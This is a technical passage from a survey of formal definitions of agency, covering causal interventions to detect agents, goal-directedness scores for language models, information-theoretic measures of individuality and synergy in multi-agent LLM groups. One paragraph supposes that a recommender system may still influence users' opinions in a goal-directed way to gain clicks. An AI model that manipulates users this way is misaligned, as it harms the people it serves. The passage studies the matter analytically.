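Scott Garrabrant, who works on related theories of agency, objected that the two sides may share control of some parts of a boundary. Garrabrant suggested defining the active part as the smallest one that contains all the information flowing out, and the perceptive part as the smallest one that contains all the information flowing in, even if they overlap. Critch proposed assigning each feature to whichever side controls it more, using the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing credit. In the three-variable system, m and e influence b equally, so this rule would produce a tie.

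Like causal blankets, the leak measures miss any dependence between the next states of the inside and the environment that remains once the past is known. If one of the two matching lamps is the inside and the other is the environment, infiltration and exfiltration are both zero, because each formula includes the next state of only one side. The boundary would therefore appear perfect, even though the lamps' next states share 0.531 bits given the past.

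They do detect the lamp's button. With the lamp as the inside and the button as the environment, infiltration is 1 bit if people press the button half the time, 0.469 bits if they press it one time in ten, and 0.081 bits if one time in a hundred. If nobody presses the button, infiltration is zero and the lamp appears sealed off from it, although the wiring is the same in every case.

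## Finding agents by intervention

If nobody ever presses the lamp's button, no record of the lamp can show what the button does, but an experimenter can find out by pressing it. In *Discovering Agents*, Kenton and colleagues used experiments of this kind to give what they call the first formal causal definition of agents. By their definition, an agent is a system that would change its policy if its actions had different effects. A firm that sets its price to maximise profit is an agent, because it would choose another price if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price.

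Orseau and colleagues had earlier defined an agent as a system whose behaviour is much shorter to describe if it is assumed to have a goal. Kenton and colleagues object that the description of a single choice between left and right is too short to compress. They add that a description of what a system actually does cannot distinguish purpose from a lucky accident.

### Rules as variables

In the earlier example of the mouse on the ice, call the mouse's step D, the square where it ends up X, and whether it gets the cheese U. The step goes as intended with probability p = 0.75, and the cheese is on the right with probability q = 0.9. Going right therefore beats going left by

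$$(2p-1)(2q-1) = 0.5 \times 0.8 = 0.4$$

which is the difference between a 70 per cent and a 30 per cent chance of cheese. If exactly one of p and q falls below ½, the sign changes and going left is better.

D, X and U are *object-level variables*, which take new values on every trial. For each one, Kenton and colleagues add a *mechanism variable*, marked with a tilde, which holds the rule that determines its value. X̃ holds the chance of slipping, Ũ the odds for the cheese and D̃ the mouse's decision rule. Pushing the mouse to the right on one trial is an intervention on D. Moving the cheese for a series of trials is an intervention on Ũ, and the mouse can learn about the change and adjust its decision rule. To measure D̃, an experimenter watches many trials after the mouse has finished learning.

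The mouse's rule is a parity system. Suppose an observer studies mice in many environments, where p is equally likely to be 0.25 or 0.75 and q, independently, is equally likely to be 0.1 or 0.9. The mice go right exactly when p and q are on the same side of ½. Half of them go right on either kind of ice, and half go right whichever side the cheese is usually on. An observer who compared their choices with each condition separately would conclude that mice care about neither the ice nor the cheese.

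### Leave-one-out discovery

An experimenter can avoid this trap by holding one condition fixed while changing the other. Kenton and colleagues do so for every pair of variables, object-level and mechanism alike. To decide whether W directly influences V:

1. Fix all the other variables at some setting.
2. Set W to one value and then another, and compare the distributions of V.
3. If the distributions differ, draw an arrow from W to V.
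4. If they don't, try other values of W and other settings of the remaining variables. Leave out the arrow only when none of them makes a difference.

They call this *leave-one-out* discovery, because each experiment sets every variable except the one being observed. It works even if the variables influence each other in cycles, as can happen when the decision rules of two competing agents depend on each other.

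In the mouse example, the procedure finds arrows from both X̃ and Ũ to D̃, but only if the experimenter makes large enough changes. Moving q from 0.9 to 0.6 leaves the mouse going right, because right is still the better choice.

### Separating goals from means

The mouse responds to the ice as well as to the cheese, but it cares about the ice only because slipping can cost it the cheese. To tell the two apart, Kenton and colleagues define a *terminal edge*. An arrow from W̃ to Ṽ is terminal if it passes two tests:

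- V's rule still responds to W's rule after the experimenter has stopped W from affecting anything else.
- V's rule no longer responds once the experimenter has stopped V from affecting anything else.

The arrow from Ũ to D̃ passes both tests. It passes the first because getting the cheese affects nothing else in the model, so there is nothing to cut, and the mouse responds to the cheese's location. For the second test, the experimenter could install a conveyor that always carries the mouse to the right-hand square. The mouse then stops adapting because its step makes no difference.

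The arrow from X̃ to D̃ fails the first test. If the experimenter hands out cheese at random, regardless of where the mouse ends up, the mouse has no reason to respond to changes in the ice.

The last step labels a variable a decision if its mechanism receives a terminal edge, and a utility if its mechanism sends one out. A utility is something an agent values for its own sake. Decisions and utilities joined by terminal edges belong to the same agent. A model with no terminal edges, such as a plain chain of causes, contains no agents.

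The extra variables can reveal influence that is missing from an ordinary diagram. One proposal for making recommendation systems safer was to reward them for clicks predicted by a model of the user, so that they would gain nothing from changing the real user's opinions. Kenton and colleagues point out that such a model is usually built from past user data, so if people reacted differently to recommendations, the predictions would change, and so would the system's policy. By the adaptation test, the system may therefore still be influencing users in a goal-directed way.

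### Five assumptions

The proof that the labels are correct relies on five assumptions.

| Assumption | What it rules out |
|---|---|
| Each linked group of decisions and utilities belongs to one agent and contains at least one of each | Two agents with the same utility; an agent whose decision does not itself affect its utility |
| Agents respond optimally to every change of rules | Slow learners, habits, mistakes and unnoticed changes |
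| Agents always break ties in the same way | Switching between equally good options for no reason |
| Only decisions have mechanisms that receive terminal edges | Anything other than an agent that adapts in the same pattern |
| Experimenters can give any variable any deterministic rule | Systems with rules that nobody can change |

Kenton and colleagues regard the first assumption as the most restrictive. If a robot and the person it helps share one utility, the method merges them into a single agent. It can also overlook an agent that benefits only through other people's expectations. For example, it would not label an employer's payment of a year-end bonus as a decision, because the payment itself benefits only the worker. The employer benefits from having a policy of paying bonuses, which makes the worker try harder all year.

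Much of the argument depends on the fourth assumption, that only agents adapt in this pattern. The proof does not establish this, so anything else that adapted in this pattern would also be labelled an agent.

The method can find decisions without the full second assumption. It is enough that the table includes something that matters to the agent, either the goal or a step on the way to it, and that the experimenter can change the best policy in a way the agent can respond to. Under these weaker conditions, however, the method may also label other things as decisions.

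### The three test systems under intervention

In the parity system, holding the lamp's state S at 0 and changing the button E from 0 to 1 changes the next state S' from 0 to 1. Setting S' from outside changes neither S nor E. The experiment therefore reveals both arrows into S' and identifies S' as the common effect, which no amount of observational data could do.

This works because S is in the table. *Causal Information Exchange as a Necessary Condition for Adaptive Regulation* (LuValle, Uthamacumaran and Zenil, 2026) discusses a response that is the XOR of an intervention and an unrecorded fair coin. If the coin could be held fixed, changing the intervention would reverse each outcome. But the distribution of outcomes is the same under either intervention, so the mutual information between intervention and response is zero. The same happens with the lamp if nobody records S. Kenton and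 colleagues define a direct influence by whether one variable appears in another's equation, so their proof that leave-one-out always finds the correct graph needs an exception for influences that unrecorded noise masks completely.

In the copy system, the experimenter can turn the lamp on and the pilot light off, a combination that never occurs in the data, and see which one the lamp's later state depends on.

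If the experimenter holds the heating's action A fixed in the regulator system, raising the disturbance D by one unit raises the room's temperature V by one unit, at any gain. About 17 runs at each of two values of D can detect this effect 80 per cent of the time at the 5 per cent level, whereas a correlation test on passive data needed 157,000 rows at g = 0.99. Setting A and V in turn also corrects the arrow that the PC algorithm reversed, because V responds to A but not vice versa.

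### The price, and cheaper experiments

Leave-one-out discovery requires observing each of the n variables under every setting of the other n − 1. If each variable has k values, this takes n × kⁿ⁻¹ interventional distributions, each of which takes many runs to estimate. For two-valued variables, that is 5,120 distributions with ten variables and 10,485,760 with twenty.

Mechanism variables greatly increase the number of distributions needed. A two-valued variable with m two-valued causes can follow any of 2^(2^m) deterministic rules, which is 4 for one cause and 256 for three. Even for the mouse's six variables, an experimenter who uses only deterministic rules needs 640 distributions.

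A less demanding approach is to measure total effects by setting one variable at a time and letting the rest run freely. Another is to change one variable while holding the others at their default values.

| Method | Distributions for 10 two-valued variables | For 20 | Influences it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | 5,120 | 10,485,760 | Those that unrecorded noise masks |
| One change from a default | 100 | 400 | Those that the default switches off |
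| Total effects | 20 | 40 | Exact parity and exact cancellation |

Total effects don't reveal the button's influence on the lamp, because the lamp is equally likely to be lit next whether or not the experimenter presses the button. They also don't reveal the weather's effect on the room at g = 1, because the heating, which is not held fixed, cancels it.

Changing one thing at a time from a default finds both of these, as long as the default holds the heating fixed. But it misses causes that duplicate each other. If a lamp has two power supplies and either is enough, switching off one while the other stays on has no effect, so neither appears to matter.

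Both of the less demanding methods miss some influences. Suppose the lamp also has a mains switch, which is off by default, and the button works only when the mains is on. Pressing the button from the default setting does nothing. If the mains switch is instead set at random, so that it is on half the time, the lamp is lit at the next step a quarter of the time whether or not the experimenter presses the button.

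*On the Number of Experiments Sufficient and in the Worst Case Necessary* (Eberhardt, Glymour and Scheines, 2012) describes a procedure that randomises many variables at once. It needs about log₂N + 1 experiments for N variables, so 4 are enough for ten variables and 5 for twenty. Randomising one variable at a time would take up to N − 1. Both results assume no hidden common causes, no feedback, and independences that match the causal graph in every experiment.

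The last condition is again faithfulness, which the test systems violate. If the experimenter randomises the lamp's state S and its button with fair coins, each on its own is independent of the next state. Unfair coins help, because if S is set to 1 only a quarter of the time, the button and the next state share 0.189 bits of information. With the regulator at g = 1, randomising the weather suggests that the weather has no effect on the room, while randomising the heating shows that it does. Because these two results contradict each other, the investigator can tell that an assumption has failed.

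Kenton and colleagues note that such shortcuts could replace leave-one-out where their assumptions hold. In the comments on their online summary, Zachary Kenton suggested merging variables when there are too many to test. He expected that the test would still detect whether any agent is present, but not how many there are or which variables get the labels. Tom Everitt, a coauthor, said in the same comments that the work's main value was conceptual, because an experiment that could be run in principle can settle what a claim about agency means.

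### Which system adapts?

An agent can respond only to changes that it notices. Suppose the mouse has been going right, and the experimenter moves the cheese so that going right succeeds 30 per cent of the time instead of 70. If the mouse learns only from whether it gets the cheese, it needs about nine trials, on average, to collect evidence favouring a change by 20 to 1. An experimenter who stopped after three trials might conclude that the mouse was not an agent.

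Some systems never adapt, however long the experiment lasts. If somebody rewires a heater so that it cools the room, an installed thermostat will still switch it on when the room gets cold. Kenton and colleagues therefore say that the thermostat is not an agent. The thermostat together with the process that created it is an agent, because its designers would have built it differently if they had known about the rewiring.

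In the regulator example, reversing the heating's effect gives V = D − A + N. A controller with its gain fixed at 1 then makes the weather's effect worse, and the variance of V rises from 2 to 6. An engineer, or a controller that tunes itself, would change the gain to −1 and bring the variance back to 2. If the system includes whoever or whatever does the tuning, the method labels A as a decision and V as its goal. If the controller is fixed, the method applies neither label, even though the controller keeps the room's temperature just as steady before the reversal.

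Kenton and colleagues apply the same reasoning to reinforcement learning, in which a program learns a policy from rewards. The training process is an agent because it would produce a different policy in a different environment. The finished policy no longer changes, so it generally isn't an agent.

This verdict depends on what counts as a change of policy. In *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024) consider a mouse that can see where the cheese is and walks towards it. If the cheese's position is modelled as an ordinary variable, the mouse follows one fixed rule, "go to the cheese", and the method finds no agent. If the position is modelled as a mechanism variable, the mouse's rule changes with it and the method finds an agent. MacDermott and colleagues object that these are essentially the same causal model, and that the definition doesn't specify which variables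 are mechanisms.

Ryan Carey, who works on causal models of incentives, raised the same difficulty in the comments on the summary by Kenton and colleagues. Physical systems do not come divided into rules and the events they govern, and Carey doubted that there is a right answer to whether a spinal reflex counts as a policy. Everitt replied that repeated trials provide a natural division. In a repeated game, a player's rule in the second round can depend on what happened in the first. Leaving the first round out of the graph turns that dependence into an arrow between mechanisms. Everitt attributed the decision behind a reflex to evolution, because human reflexes would have been different if humans had evolved in a different world.

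The reply works best for systems that learn slowly between trials. Roman Leventov, another commenter, pointed out that people can change their policy after a single event, and that others may anticipate this. It is then harder to separate one trial from the rule for all trials.

Language models also blur this distinction, because a model with fixed weights can learn from the text in its context. *Where Should LLM Agents Adapt at Test Time?* (2026) tested the model Qwen3.5-9B on 109 tasks in four environments. Keeping a record of earlier attempts in the model's context raised its mean success rate from 28.8 to 49.4 per cent. Updating its weights as well raised the rate to 51.6 per cent, so most of the improvement came without changing the weights. Whether such a model has a frozen policy depends on whether the policy includes how the model uses its context.

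A related experiment comes closer to the adaptation criterion. *When Successful Strategies Fail* (2026) takes a task that an agent has solved and, without telling the agent, changes the environment so that its strategy no longer works. The objective stays the same. The drop in performance measures how poorly the agent adapts, and training on altered environments reduced the drop on new ones. An agent that performs poorly may not have noticed the change, or may have noticed it but been unable to find another strategy.

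### The labels depend on the variables

Even with perfect experiments, the choice of variables to include can change which ones are identified as decisions and goals. Kenton and colleagues give the example of a blueprint for a thermometer, the thermometer built from it, and whether its readings are correct. With all three in the model, the blueprint is the decision and correct readings are the goal. Without the blueprint, the thermometer becomes the decision. If the model instead omits whether the readings are correct, the blueprint is the decision and the thermometer is the goal. These answers are compatible because each describes the same design process with part of it left out.

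The number of agents can also depend on how detailed the model is. In one common type of learning system, an *actor* chooses actions and a *critic* predicts how much reward they will bring. A detailed model contains two agents, because the actor learns to choose actions for which the critic predicts high reward, while the critic learns to predict accurately. A coarser model of the same system contains one agent that pursues reward.

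Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) generalise the point in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*. They argue that a system's boundary, the source of its actions, its goals and its ability to adapt all depend on the observer's choice of frame. For example, a policy that always gives the same response to the same input is adaptive if any change of output counts as adaptation, but fixed if only a change in the mapping from inputs to outputs counts. On this view, the experiments still have definite results within a chosen frame, but the definition can give different answers in different frames.

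Identifying a decision variable also doesn't locate the agent's physical boundary. In the mouse example, the label on D identifies a choice, but the graph doesn't show whether the whiskers, or the ice under the mouse's feet, belong to the mouse. Adding a nerve signal that controls the step could move the label from the step to the signal without changing where the animal ends. The causal method and the blanket methods therefore serve different purposes. To find the mouse's boundary, one still has to work out which parts of the world produce its decision.

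### One decision in two shares

Synergy can cause a further problem if the variables in the table contain only parts of a decision. Suppose the mouse's brain controls its legs through two wires, D₁ and D₂. The mouse steps right if the wires carry different bits and left if they carry the same bit.

In one design, D₁ is a fair random bit, and the brain reads it before setting D₂. When the cheese moves from right to left, the rule for D₂ changes from "differ from D₁" to "match D₁". Each wire still carries a 1 half the time, so measuring either wire alone would show no change. But D̃₂ contains the whole rule for setting D₂ from D₁, so leave-one-out discovery detects the adaptation. It labels D₂ as the decision and D₁ as an ordinary chance variable.

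In another design, the brain tosses a coin that nobody records and uses it to set both wires. Setting D₁ from outside has no effect on D₂, so the graph has no arrow between them. Taken separately, each wire's rule is "a fair coin" both before and after the cheese moves. The method finds no change in either rule, so it finds no decision, even though the mouse adapts perfectly.

Kenton and colleagues' formal framework excludes this case by requiring the unrecorded influences on different variables to be independent. Recording the coin would make the decision detectable again, and so would merging the two wires into one variable with four values. But an investigator has to know which columns to merge. Twenty columns contain 190 pairs, and 15,504 groups of five if the brain uses five shares. The definition is sound once the table contains the right variables, but finding them is the same search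 problem that interventions seemed to have solved.

### Measuring how goal-directed a system is

*Discovering Agents* gives a yes-or-no answer, and even a tiny adaptation counts as a yes. MacDermott and colleagues, who include two of its authors, replaced this with a measure of degree called maximum entropy goal-directedness. It tests how well an assumed goal predicts behaviour:

1. Choose a possible goal, such as getting the cheese.
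2. For each level of success, find the most random policy that achieves it.
3. Take whichever of these policies best predicts what the system actually does.
4. Score how much better it predicts than guessing at random.

A mouse that sees the cheese and walks towards it 80 per cent of the time scores 0.28 bits, and one that always walks towards it scores 1 bit. In this example, the score equals the mutual information between the cheese's position and the mouse's step. A mouse that always walked away from the cheese would also score 1 bit, because the measure does not distinguish pursuing an outcome from avoiding it.

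LuValle and colleagues found a similar ambiguity in a measure that tracks how interventions spread across a boundary chosen in advance. They constructed controllers with identical information profiles, one that regulates successfully and one that does the opposite. Similarly, the heating controller's action shares 0.5 bits with the weather at gains of both 1 and −1, but the room's temperature has a variance of 2 in one case and 6 in the other.

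The goal-directedness score also depends on which goals the investigator considers. Any deterministic policy gets the maximum score if those goals include performing exactly the actions it performs. Two nearly identical policies can get very different scores if a single difference at the start leads them to different places. MacDermott and colleagues suggest measuring goal-directedness under interventions, as the earlier method does, to distinguish real goals from outcomes that merely accompany them.

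*Robust agents learn causal world models* (2024) reverses the adaptation test by using an agent's choices to discover the structure of its environment. Suppose the mouse knows q but we don't. We mix its usual environment with one in which the cheese is always on the left, and tell it the proportions. If it switches from left to right when the usual environment makes up 55.6 per cent of the mixture, then 0.556q = 0.5, so q must be 0.9. We can therefore learn what an agent knows about cause and effect from its choices, provided it always adapts correctly.

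Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, separate effort from ability. They ask how far a model's performance rises above random choice, as a fraction of what it could achieve by fully using its abilities:

$$\text{goal-directedness} = \frac{\text{actual} - \text{random}}{\text{achievable} - \text{random}}$$

A model that measures badly can still score 1 if it makes full use of the ability it has. In one task, models had to find the two tallest blocks using noisy measurements and build a tower from them. The experimenters estimated the result each model could achieve from how accurately it estimated heights when that was its only task. Most of the models, all from early 2025 or before, fell short of that result, often because they took too few measurements when measuring was just one step in a larger task. This test starts with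 a known agent and a goal that the experimenters assign, so it cannot find agents in an unlabelled table.

Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, ran an experiment similar to the test for terminal edges. They asked the model GPT-OSS-20B to reach a goal square in a grid. When a locked door blocked the way, the model fetched the key in every run. They then removed the door, which made the key useless, much as handing out cheese at random makes the ice irrelevant to the mouse. The model still picked up the key in 17 per cent of runs, and 75 per cent of its non-optimal moves were towards the key.

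The model may have picked up some of those keys only because they were on its way. But when two equally short paths led to the goal and only one contained a useless key, the model picked up the key in 67 per cent of runs. Under the yes-or-no definition, a key counts as a goal in itself if the policy still responds to its position when it is no longer useful. A habit of picking up keys, learned where keys usually open doors, would produce the same behaviour, but it would violate the assumption that agents respond optimally.

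## Measures of individuality based on prediction over time

Krakauer and colleagues propose a test of individuality based on how well a group's future can be predicted from the group itself. Ecologists can apply this test to census records, even though they usually can't intervene in what they study. More familiar signs of life, such as reproduction, have exceptions. Most worker ants never reproduce, and a virus can't copy itself without its host's machinery, but an ant colony and a virus both persist.

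Suppose we split the columns of a table into a system S and an environment E, and let S' be the system's next state. Krakauer and colleagues use three quantities:

$$A^* = I(S';S), \qquad A = I(S';S \mid E), \qquad nC = I(S';E \mid S)$$

A* is all the information that the system's present state provides about its next state. A is the information that the system's present state adds when the environment's present state is already known. Both measure autonomy. (This A is unrelated to the action A in the regulator system.) The remaining quantity, nC or *non-closure*, is the information that the environment's present state adds about the system's next state when the system's present state is already known. If nC is zero, the system is *informationally closed*.

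The chain rule splits the information that S and E together carry about S' in two ways, depending on which of them we learn first:

$$I(S';S,E) = I(S';S) + I(S';E \mid S) = I(S';E) + I(S';S \mid E)$$

Therefore

$$A^* + nC = A + I(S';E)$$

When the system and the environment carry the same information about S', A* attributes it to the system and A attributes it to the environment.

### Scores for the test systems

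The table gives all four quantities in bits. For the regulator, the gain is 1 and the timing is the same as for causal blankets. The heating responds to the weather in the same row, and the room responds one row later.

| System S | Environment E | A* | A | nC | I(S';E) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lamp | Button (parity) | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Lamp | Pilot light (copy) | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Lamp that keeps its state | An unrelated coin | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
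| Room | Weather and heating | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Room and heating | Weather | 0.208 | 0.5 | 0.292 | 0 |

If we treated the pilot light in the copy system as the system, it would get the same four scores as the lamp, because the two always show the same state. We therefore can't tell from the scores that the lamp keeps its own state while the pilot light only copies it.

A* can also be high because the environment, rather than the system, has memory. In a worked example by Krakauer and colleagues, the system and the environment are each a single two-valued unit, with adjustable influences between them. In one setting, the environment keeps its state 98 per cent of the time. A system that copies the environment's last state then has an A* of 0.87 bits, although its A is zero because it has no memory of its own. Krakauer and colleagues describe high A* in such cases as adaptation to the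 environment, but an outdoor thermometer would also have a high A*, because it tracks a temperature that changes slowly.

The regulator shows a more serious problem. If the system is the room together with its heating, A* depends on the gain as follows:

| Gain g | Effect of the heating | Variance of the room's temperature | A* (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | Reinforces the weather | 6 | 1.000 |
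| 0 | Ignores the weather | 3 | 0.292 |
| 1 | Cancels the weather | 2 | 0.208 |

The controller that regulates worst has the highest A*, and A is 0.5 bits for all three controllers. Mutual information measures how much of a variable's variation we can predict, and a good regulator removes the predictable part. If the aim is to find agents that hold something steady, this is a fault in the definition that more data would not correct. Krakauer and colleagues say that a full account of individuals also needs mechanisms that correct deviations, but none of the three scores measures this.

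The scores also depend on the time step. If people press the lamp's button one minute in a hundred, A* is 0.919 bits when the rows are a minute apart, but 0.013 bits when they are 100 minutes apart. Krakauer and colleagues expect that researchers will usually have to find the right time step, like the right boundary, through the analysis itself.

### Redundancy minus synergy

Partial information decomposition shows how the two autonomy measures differ. A* is the redundancy between system and environment plus the information unique to the system. A is their synergy plus the same unique information. Subtracting one from the other gives

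$$A^* - A = \text{redundancy} - \text{synergy} = I(S';E) - nC$$

The dispute over how to measure redundancy doesn't affect this difference, because the mutual informations alone determine it.

Krakauer and colleagues call the difference *non-trivial informational closure*. A lamp connected to nothing is only trivially closed, and its difference is zero. The lamp with a pilot light scores +1 because it shares information with its environment, yet the environment adds nothing to the prediction. The parity system scores −1 because all its information is synergistic. The room and heating together score −0.292.

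In their 2014 preprint, Krakauer and colleagues expected A* − A to be high when an individual and its environment have "complex synergistic relationships", and suggested it as a measure for communities of organisms. This has the sign backwards, because XOR is synergistic and they give it in the same preprint as the standard example of A* being smaller than A.

The version published in 2020 corrects the sign. Krakauer and colleagues now call A* *organismal individuality* and A *colonial individuality*, so synergy with the environment counts towards the colonial kind. They intend the colonial kind to describe organisms such as microbes, which store little information about their environment and regulate themselves by constantly interacting with it. A high value of A* − A now means that a system already contains information about its environment, for example through inheritance, and a low value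 means that it depends more on interaction. They call nC *environmentally determined individuality*.

The isolated lamp has an nC of zero but scores a full bit on both measures of individuality, although Krakauer and colleagues write that a system with minimal nC is insensitive to its environment and so is neither organismal nor colonial. In the parity system, A and nC are equal because neither the lamp nor the button carries any information alone. The same bit therefore counts both as the lamp's colonial individuality and as its determination by the environment. In the worked example, these two scores also become almost indistinguishable as the joint influence of system and environment grows.

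### Growing a boundary one column at a time

Krakauer and colleagues propose finding an individual's boundary by moving columns from the environment into the system and checking how autonomy and non-closure change. A column probably belongs to the individual if adding it raises autonomy and lowers non-closure, and it is unnecessary if autonomy stays the same. The individual is the largest set reached before additions stop helping.

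Let ΔS be the added column. The new value of A* is

$$A^*_{\text{new}} = A^* + I(\Delta S';S \mid S') + I(S',\Delta S';\Delta S \mid S)$$

Neither added term can be negative, so A* never falls as the system grows. Krakauer and colleagues prove the same for A. The whole table therefore always has the highest score, though smaller sets may tie with it, so the boundary depends entirely on the rule for when to stop growing the system.

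The proposed rule can group unrelated things into one individual, because A* does not test whether a group can be cut in two without losing information. A lamp that keeps its state has an A* of 1 bit, and adding an unrelated lamp in another city raises it to 2. Twenty such lamps score 20 bits, and the search would return all of them as one individual. Estimation errors make this worse. If five unrelated coins are tossed afresh in each of 1,000 rows, an estimate based on simple counts of the combinations will wrongly show the group carrying about 0.8 bits from one row to the next.

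In 2020, Krakauer and colleagues acknowledged that precise boundaries require a penalty for size, but they did not propose one. The choice of penalty can change where the boundary falls. A lamp that keeps its state nine times in ten adds 0.531 bits, so it would be worth including with a penalty of 0.5 bits per column but not with a penalty of 0.6 bits.

The two autonomy measures can also give different boundaries. When we add the button to the lamp in the parity system, A* rises from 0 to 1 bit and nC falls from 1 to 0, so the button appears to belong to the lamp. But A is 1 bit with or without the button, so by that measure the button is unnecessary.

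Synergy can stop the search too early. Suppose X₁ and X₂ are fair coins tossed afresh at every step, and the next state of X₀ is X₁ XOR X₂. The search starts from X₀.

| System | A* | A | nC |
|---|---|---|---|
| X₀ | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| X₀ and X₁ | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| X₀ and X₂ | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| All three | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Adding either coin alone leaves A* at zero, so a search that uses A* stops at X₀, although adding both coins would raise A* by 1 bit. A search that uses A adds whichever coin it tries first and then stops, so it has two possible answers. In both cases, 1 bit is still flowing in from outside when the search ends, so non-closure gives a warning. It doesn't show which columns are missing, and with a longer parity rule the search would have to add many columns at once before A* changed.

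Rajpal and colleagues avoided stepwise growth by scoring groups of each size directly, and they divided A* by the number of species in the group. Two unrelated lamps then score 1 bit per column whether we treat them together or separately, so merging them gains nothing. The three columns in the XOR example score a third of a bit per column as a group, but zero when scored separately. However, averaging also penalises any part that is less predictable than the rest, so an animal with a perfect memory and a noisy eye would score higher without the eye.

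A further experiment by Rajpal and colleagues supports the conclusion that the groups in their simulated ecosystem reflect real interactions. When all species interacted with equal strength, no organisation beyond pairs appeared. In the original model at low mutation rates, high-scoring groups of six had markedly asymmetric interactions, including predator–prey relations. The calculations assumed Gaussian variables, so they could not have detected a group held together only by a parity rule.

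### Synergy as a sign of a collective

Krakauer and colleagues count synergy between a system and its environment towards the system's individuality. One could also take it as evidence that the two are parts of one thing. Riedl and Rosas (2026), in *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition*, require synergy for any claim that a whole is more than the sum of its parts. They would call a system's behaviour emergent only if its parts jointly carry information about a relevant outcome that none of them carries alone. They argue that researchers use "emergence" and "synergy" so loosely, for anything from circuits inside a language model to teams of people and machines, that nobody can compare the claims or properly dispute them.

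They describe several tests. *Emergence capacity* takes two parts and measures the synergy in what their present states say about their joint next state. The *practical criterion* uses a feature V of the whole system, such as the total of all its parts, and asks whether V predicts its own future better than the parts do:

$$\Psi = I(V;V') - \sum_k I(X_k;V')$$

Both tests work on the earlier pair of lamps. Let V be whether the two lamps match. Each lamp is random on its own, but V stays the same from one step to the next nine times in ten. V carries 0.531 bits of information about its own future and neither lamp alone carries any, so Ψ is 0.531 bits. The emergence capacity is also 0.531 bits.

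Other pairs of lamps are more troublesome. The last two columns below give the emergence capacity under two measures of redundancy. The minimum mutual information measure (MMI) sets redundancy to the smaller of the amounts of information that the two sources carry. The other measure sets it to zero when the sources are independent.

| Two lamps | A* of one lamp | A* of the pair | Synergy (MMI) | Synergy (no redundancy) |
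|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each keeps its own state | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| They swap states at every step | 0 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| They tend to keep matching | 0 | 0.531 | 0.531 | 0.531 |

Under MMI, two unrelated lamps have one bit of synergy. Riedl and Rosas note that MMI can give positive redundancy for uncorrelated sources. Because the parts of a decomposition must add up to a fixed total, any extra redundancy brings an equal amount of extra synergy.

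Setting redundancy to zero corrects the first row, but it also gives the swapping lamps zero synergy. There is a good case for calling the lamps a collective, since together they preserve 2 bits indefinitely while each alone preserves nothing. A redundancy measure that is unaffected by relabelling the target cannot separate these two rows, because the joint next state contains the same two facts in both cases and only their labels differ.

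A positive Ψ does not establish interaction either. Suppose ten people who have never met each write down a number every day, and each person's numbers have a correlation of 0.9 from one day to the next. If V is the total and we record only whether each quantity is above or below average, Ψ is about 0.16 bits. Yesterday's total predicts today's total well, but each person contributes too little to the total for their number alone to predict much of it.

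A negative Ψ is inconclusive, as Riedl and Rosas point out, because the formula subtracts redundant information once for every part that carries it. Suppose each pair of matching lamps is also permanently red or blue, with equal probability, and V includes the colour. V now carries 1.531 bits about its future, but each lamp carries 1 bit because it shows the colour, so Ψ is −0.469 bits even though the 0.531 bits of synergy are still present.

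### Groups of language-model agents

*Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models* (Riedl, 2025) applied these tests to groups of ten GPT-4.1 agents. Each agent guessed a number from 0 to 50, and the group won if the guesses added up to a hidden target. The agents could not communicate and did not know the size of their group. After each round, they learned only whether the total was too high or too low. If the agents all respond in the same way, the total swings back and forth past the target, so they need to respond differently from one another.

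Riedl ran 200 groups in each of three conditions. In the plain condition, agents received only the instructions for the game. In the persona condition, each agent also received a character, such as a quantum computing engineer who loves classical music. In the theory-of-mind condition, agents had a character and were also told to think about what the others might guess. Success rates did not differ significantly between the conditions.

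The emergence capacity test was significant in 37 per cent of plain groups, 44 per cent of persona groups and 18 per cent of theory-of-mind groups. On the practical criterion, only about 3.5 per cent of groups were individually significant at the 5 per cent level, fewer than expected by chance. But the typical score was slightly above its comparison value in all three conditions, so the evidence comes from a small shift across many groups.

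The comparison value came from data in which short blocks of rounds were shuffled for all agents together. This disrupts each agent's own habits as well as any interaction between agents. Two unconnected lamps that each keep their state nine times in ten have an emergence capacity of 0.531 bits under Riedl's main measure of redundancy, which agrees with MMI here. After a shuffle in blocks of two rounds, this would fall to about 0.14 bits. Agents with persistent habits could therefore pass the test without coordinating. Riedl also repeated the analysis with MMI and described it as conservative because it tends to overstate redundancy. But overstating redundancy increases the estimate of synergy.

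Riedl ran stricter checks to address the problem of habits. One removed whatever could be explained by agents simply following the feedback and halving the remaining range each time. With guesses sorted into three categories instead of two, only the theory-of-mind groups passed this check. When Riedl removed only steady trends over time, again with three categories, the plain and persona groups passed and the theory-of-mind groups did not. The choice of comparison therefore reverses which groups appear to have synergy. Riedl prefers the stricter check because it comes closer to isolating coordination, and attributes the other result to sparse data.

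After Riedl corrected for trends and chance, the guesses of three agents together predicted the group's next error in the theory-of-mind condition but not in the other two. A third agent added almost nothing to the best pair, so alignment between pairs stabilised these groups, not synergy among three agents. Agents in this condition also differed more consistently from one another. Neither synergy nor redundancy predicted success by itself, but groups with more of both did better.

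Because Riedl assigned the instructions at random, the study provides good evidence that changing them alters how a group behaves. The evidence that a group forms a higher-order whole is weaker and depends on the method. Riedl makes no claim about the agents' cognition, and notes that the study covers a single task and that its pairwise tests can miss synergy among larger groups. The study also starts with ten known agents, so it tests whether they form a collective, not where each agent's boundary lies.

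Riedl and Rosas discuss stronger evidence from inside language models. In several families of models, researchers found that components in the middle layers had more synergy with one another than those in the early and late layers. Disabling the most synergistic components hurt performance on complex tasks more than disabling redundant ones did, and untrained networks did not show the pattern. These results connect the synergy score to what the components do, though the researchers still had to choose which components to treat as parts.

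### Measuring synergy by intervention

Riedl and Rosas warn that synergy in passive data is not the same as synergy under intervention. Yang, Wang and Zhang (2026), in *Partial Effective Information Decomposition for Synergistic Causality*, calculate it for sources that an experimenter sets independently and at random, with every value equally likely. The mutual information between the sources and the target is then called *effective information*, or EI. For two sources, the synergy is

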